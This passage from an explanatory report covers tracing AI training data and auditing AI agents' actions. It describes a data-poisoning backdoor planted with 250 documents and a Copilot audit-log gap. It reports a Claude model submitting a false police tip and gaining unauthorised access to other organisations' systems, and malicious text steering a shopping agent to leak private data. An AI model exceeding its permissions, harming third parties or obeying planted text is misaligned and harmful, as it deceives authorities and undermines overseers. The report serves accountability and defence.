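There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the real one would reach the top 1,000 by chance only once in a million tries. The publisher must also show that it chose the number at random and in advance, for example with a timestamped hash.

A trainer's cleaning software might remove such numbers. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead plant plausible passages about something that doesn't exist, then test whether the model has learned the invented facts. Zhang and colleagues also count it as good evidence when a model reproduces long passages word for word. All these methods can show that a model trained on a document but not that it didn't, because a model can train on a document and remember nothing distinctive from it.

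### Watermarks that pass into other models

A text watermark can also reveal that a model was trained on a provider's outputs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in models that other developers fine-tune on it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, a trace this strong would appear by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in most realistic situations.

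The trace doesn't show how the text reached the developer. People post chatbots' answers all over the internet, so a developer who collects public web pages will pick up some of them without opening an account with the provider.

Fine-tuning may also weaken the trace. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models could learn to produce watermarked text but lost the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. The models needed far more examples to learn watermarks that barely distort word choice. SynthID-Text leaves average word probabilities unchanged, so Claude's version of it may leave a fainter trace than the earlier watermarks in these experiments.

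Image watermarks differ in how well they survive training. *BitMark* (2025) presents one that reappears in the output of models trained on marked images, while *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that the first processing stage of some image generators removes several others. In *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tracked watermarks over several generations of models, each trained partly on the output of the one before. They report that one watermark remained easy to detect in later generations even when marked images made up only 1% of the training data, while others faded and eventually disappeared. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on marked images, unless tests have shown that the watermark survives retraining.

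### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so limiting each account's use might not have been the obvious way to stop them. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

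Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records of how people used Claude. These can show what the accounts were used to ask and perhaps who controlled them, but not what the three companies later put into their training data. The accusation may well be right, but it comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't check the records.

The other methods would not have helped much. Claude's text had no watermark until August 2026, so the rival models could not be checked for traces of one. Comparing weights doesn't detect distillation, and a signed list of training data could omit the exchanges. The companies could allow a verifier to re-run parts of their training, but a company that had used fraudulent accounts would have little reason to agree.

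### Poisoned documents from a supplier

An honest trainer can record everything correctly and still produce a dangerous model if someone has tampered with the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Their trigger made the model write gibberish.

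Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In every size they tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

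For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. But when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models, so the figure of 250 may not hold for them.

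None of the proofs described above would catch this attack if the trainer had declared the poisoned documents along with the rest. The hashes would match, a re-run would reproduce the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid. A supplier's signature would only confirm where the documents came from. Someone has to examine the data or test the model to find the poison, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

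Once somebody finds a poisoned document, the trainer can use the data record to identify the supplier, pull out everything else from the same source and work out which models were trained on the document. The record needs to include a hash and a stored copy of each document as well as its web address, because the page's owner may have changed the page since it was collected.

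## Records of what AI agents did

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software, for example to open files, fill in a web form or buy something. Anyone checking later what the agent did must rely on records from the computers that handled the action, and an attacker may control one of those computers. Two well-documented failures involved no attacker. Microsoft's log left out files that its assistant had read, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find a false police tip in its own records.

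### Four places to record an action

When someone asks an agent to book a flight, up to four parts of the pipeline can keep records. The model provider runs the model, which replies with a request to use a tool. The agent host, the program that runs the agent, carries out the request. The host may send the request through a gateway, a server that passes requests on and can check them against a company's rules. The request then reaches the receiving service, which here is the airline's booking system.

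| Place | What it sees | What it can omit or invent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompts and the model's replies | It can alter or delete them, and it doesn't see what the host really did |
| Agent host | The user's instruction, each request and each result | It can hide an action, invent a result, or act without the model asking |
| Gateway | The requests that pass through it | It can change or drop a request, and it misses any that take another route |
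| Receiving service | The request and its own response | It can deny receiving a request or invent one, and it may not know who is behind it |

The provider's record is useful against a dishonest host because the host can't edit it. But the host supplies much of the record's content. For example, if the host tells the model that it booked a flight when it didn't, the provider stores that false result exactly as the host sent it.

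Companies often collect records of what AI agents did in a separate logging service, but that service can also lose or alter them. The best protection is two records from organisations that have no reason to lie for each other.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, can read and summarise a company's files. When it does, the company's audit log should show which file it read and for whom. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes didn't record the file. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, explains that this depended on how the user worded the request and could happen with any file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without the log showing it.

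It could also happen by accident. Korman came across the flaw while testing a product that relied on the log.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and on 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would follow on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to list it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same gap a year earlier.

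Microsoft's reason makes sense for the software, which it could repair for everyone at once, but less so for the log, because the repair didn't restore the missing entries. A company investigating a leak from early 2025 needs to know that someone may have read a file through Copilot even if the log doesn't show it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how many entries are missing, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the gap.

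The design also left no second record to compare with the log. When Copilot read a file, the log was supposed to show a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for a user opening a file. Korman considers this correct, since the user hadn't opened the file directly. But if the file store had kept its own list of the files it gave to Copilot, comparing that list with the log would have exposed the gap.

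Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to an agent's settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as logged. An investigator could therefore have an accurate list of an agent's actions and still not know that someone had changed its settings beforehand.

### Forward-secure logs

Cryptography can't restore an entry that nobody wrote, but it can protect existing entries from a later intruder. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a well-known method in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The host starts with a secret key $k_1$ and gives a copy to a verifier on another machine. For entry number $i$, with text $m_i$, it computes an authentication code $t_i$, which works like a signature except that the verifier needs the same secret key to check it. The host then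 replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. In simplified form,

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}(k_i,\ i,\ m_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = H(k_i).$$

Suppose an intruder takes over the host just after entry 500. The only key on the machine is $k_{501}$. The intruder can't reverse the hash to get $k_{500}$ or any earlier key, so they can't change the first 500 entries without detection. The verifier still has $k_1$ and can compute every later key from it.

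The intruder can write whatever they like from entry 501 onwards, and the codes will be valid. They can also cut off the end of the log. If they delete entries 401 to 500, the first 400 still pass every check. They can't write a new entry 401, because $k_{401}$ is gone, so the log stops at entry 400, as it would if someone had switched off the machine.

The remedy is to report the log's length to an outside party. If the host last reported at entry 480, the intruder can hide at most the 20 entries that followed. More frequent reports reduce the number of entries that can be hidden. The outside party needs to store only the latest length and code, much as a witness for a certificate log stores only the latest root.

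Mistakes in software can also make a log insecure. In 2023 Felix Dörre and Astrid Ottenhues analysed the forward-secure log in systemd, a set of basic programs that most versions of Linux use. The mathematics was sound, but they found a flaw in the program that let an attacker forge past entries without the checking tool detecting it.

Forward security also assumes that the host was honest at the start. An owner who plans to rewrite the log can keep a copy of $k_1$ and recompute every code. The method therefore protects a company from someone who breaks into its agent host, but doesn't protect customers from the company. The host could attest to the software it runs, though an owner with physical access may be able to forge the attestation.

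### Receipts signed by both sides

A customer who doesn't trust the host can ask for a record that the host can't write alone. In a simple scheme, the host numbers and signs each request, and the receiving service signs the host's signature together with the result:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{host}}(i,\ \text{request}_i), \qquad b_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{service}}(a_i,\ \text{result}_i)$$

The two signatures, with the request and the result, form receipt $i$, and both sides keep a copy. Say an agent searches for flights with an airline (1), reserves a seat (2), buys the ticket for €240 (3) and asks for an invoice (4). An auditor later gets both sets of receipts.

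| Lie | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The host deletes receipt 3 and denies buying the ticket | The host's copy jumps from 2 to 4, and the airline has the host's signature on the purchase |
| The host deletes receipts 3 and 4 | The host's copy looks complete, but the airline has two more receipts |
| The host invents a fifth request, to change the flight | The airline's signature is missing |
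| The airline claims that the ticket cost €420 | The host has the airline's signature on a price of €240 |
| The airline invents a request for extra luggage | The host's signature is missing |
| Both delete receipt 3 and sign the invoice request again as number 3 | The two copies match |

Only the last lie requires collusion. An auditor could still catch it with evidence from a third party, such as the customer's bank statement or an earlier count of the receipts.

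The second row shows the same attack as cutting off the end of a forward-secure log, with the airline as the outsider who knows how long the log was. The check works only if the airline really is an outsider. In the Copilot case, Microsoft ran the assistant, the file store and the log, so receipts signed by two of its own systems could have revealed the bug but would have offered little protection against a dishonest Microsoft.

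The airline might also sell the ticket and never return a signed receipt. The host can then prove only that it wrote a request, not that the airline received it, and an auditor can't tell whether the airline refused to sign or a message was lost. If the host waits for each receipt before sending its next request, at most one action is in doubt at a time.

The host might also buy a ticket that its user never asked for. Even if the airline did nothing wrong, both signatures would be valid and the copies would match. The record can expose this lie only if it includes something from the user.

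### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), this was one of several cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The model had been making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

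From the first night, the police had Claude's tip and Anthropic had the full transcript of the model's run. The transcript identified the sender, but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude had left the tip's name and contact fields blank. The tip read like a message from a passer-by who had seen someone matching a description. It went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

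*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police then found the matching submission in the website's records. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

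The transcript also preserved Claude's instructions, which the police record could not have shown. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. An investigator needs the instructions to tell whether an agent ignored them or they left something out.

Anthropic's records were good enough to explain the incident, so the delay came from how it searched them. According to a Korean summary of the report by Park (2026), Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. It then reviewed tests with deliberate internet access, and only later less serious cases. The operator of a link-shortening service also reported one kind of behaviour to Anthropic, which had already noticed it. A receiving service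 can therefore catch an agent on its own if the traffic looks odd enough, but a single plausible message on a tip line doesn't look odd enough.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search of agent transcripts can miss an incident. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, while preparing files for the AI evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth case, from January.

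The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious. Finding them again is somewhat reassuring about the method, but four known cases are too few to measure how often it misses one.

Signed receipts would have told the police whom to ask, but only if someone there had opened the spam folder, so receipts alone would not have shortened the delay.

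### Identity and delegated authority

Several standards and proposals could give receiving services better information about agents. The most mature is OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard finalized in 2020, defines a token that can name both a user and the program acting for them. The token is much like the ones GitHub gives its workflows.

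The token can also list programs that handled the task earlier, but under the standard, services should not use that list to decide access. This caution is sensible because the earlier programs don't sign the token, so a reader has to trust the issuing server's account of what they did.

A 2025 proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would have the user approve a particular agent by name. It began as an individual internet draft. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it, so services can't rely on it as they would on a standard.

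An IETF working group on Web Bot Auth is developing a way for the operators of bots and agents to sign their web requests, building on a finished standard for signing web messages. In the early drafts, the signature had to cover the site's address and a period of validity, but it didn't have to cover the contents of a form. A minimal signature could have shown the Philadelphia police that Anthropic's software had contacted their site, but it would not have tied Anthropic to the words of the tip. The signature has to cover the whole request to serve as a record of what an agent did.

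Payment systems come closest to supplying the user's missing signature. In September 2025 Google, with more than 60 other organisations, announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket and the user signs to approve the purchase. If the user is away, they sign limits in advance, such as a product and a maximum price, and the agent buys within them. A host that bought an unwanted ticket would have no mandate for the purchase.

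The signature on a mandate is good evidence in a dispute over whether the user agreed to a purchase, but it doesn't show why the agent recommended the product or whether it chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2 and found that malicious text could change how it ranked products and make it reveal private user data. A user who approves the top-ranked product after such an attack still produces a valid mandate.

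The identity standards are further along than any common format for recording what agents do. This is understandable, since a service has to decide whether to admit an agent before it has any actions to record. But a company that adopts only the identity standards will know which agent it admitted and still depend on a single log for what the agent did next.

### The privacy objection

A complete record of an agent's actions can reveal a great deal about its user. If the agent handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments, the record will be more detailed than any diary most people would keep. Employers, courts and thieves could all want it. Receipts make this worse in one respect, because the user can't plausibly deny an action when two parties have signed a record of it.

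The usual compromise is to record less. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately limits its audit log to metadata, omitting what people type to Copilot. Investigators can get the prompts through a separate tool for legal and compliance cases. This division seems reasonable. Metadata can show that Copilot read a file, as long as the log entry exists, and a security team can look for suspicious patterns without reading everyone's conversations. But metadata wouldn't have explained the Philadelphia tip, because that required the text of the instructions.

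A log can also contain a hash of each request instead of the request itself. A plain hash protects short entries poorly. If a clinic offers 200 kinds of appointment, anyone can hash all 200 and see which one matches. The host should therefore add a long random number $r$ and record

$$c = H(r,\ \text{request}).$$

The user keeps $r$ and the request, and can reveal both if there is a dispute. If everyone who holds them deletes them, the log still passes its checks but nobody can recover the request from it. But the time of each action and the name of the service may still be visible, and these can be revealing on their own, for example if they show weekly contact with a cancer clinic.

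Deciding how long and how widely to search is harder. Anthropic searched its own tests and internal use, and according to Park's summary, the company knows of no October case that involved customer data. A similar search of customers' conversations might find more harm, but it would also mean scanning the private affairs of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

Signed requests raise the same concern about tracking that led Google to use a new key for every Pixel photograph. A key shared by all of an operator's agents would stop websites from using it to link one user's visits, but then only the operator could identify the user responsible for a request.

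Some services also need to accept people who won't identify themselves. A police tip line that required a signature from every visitor would lose frightened witnesses, so it has to accept unsigned tips. An agent whose operator wants to hide can send one too.
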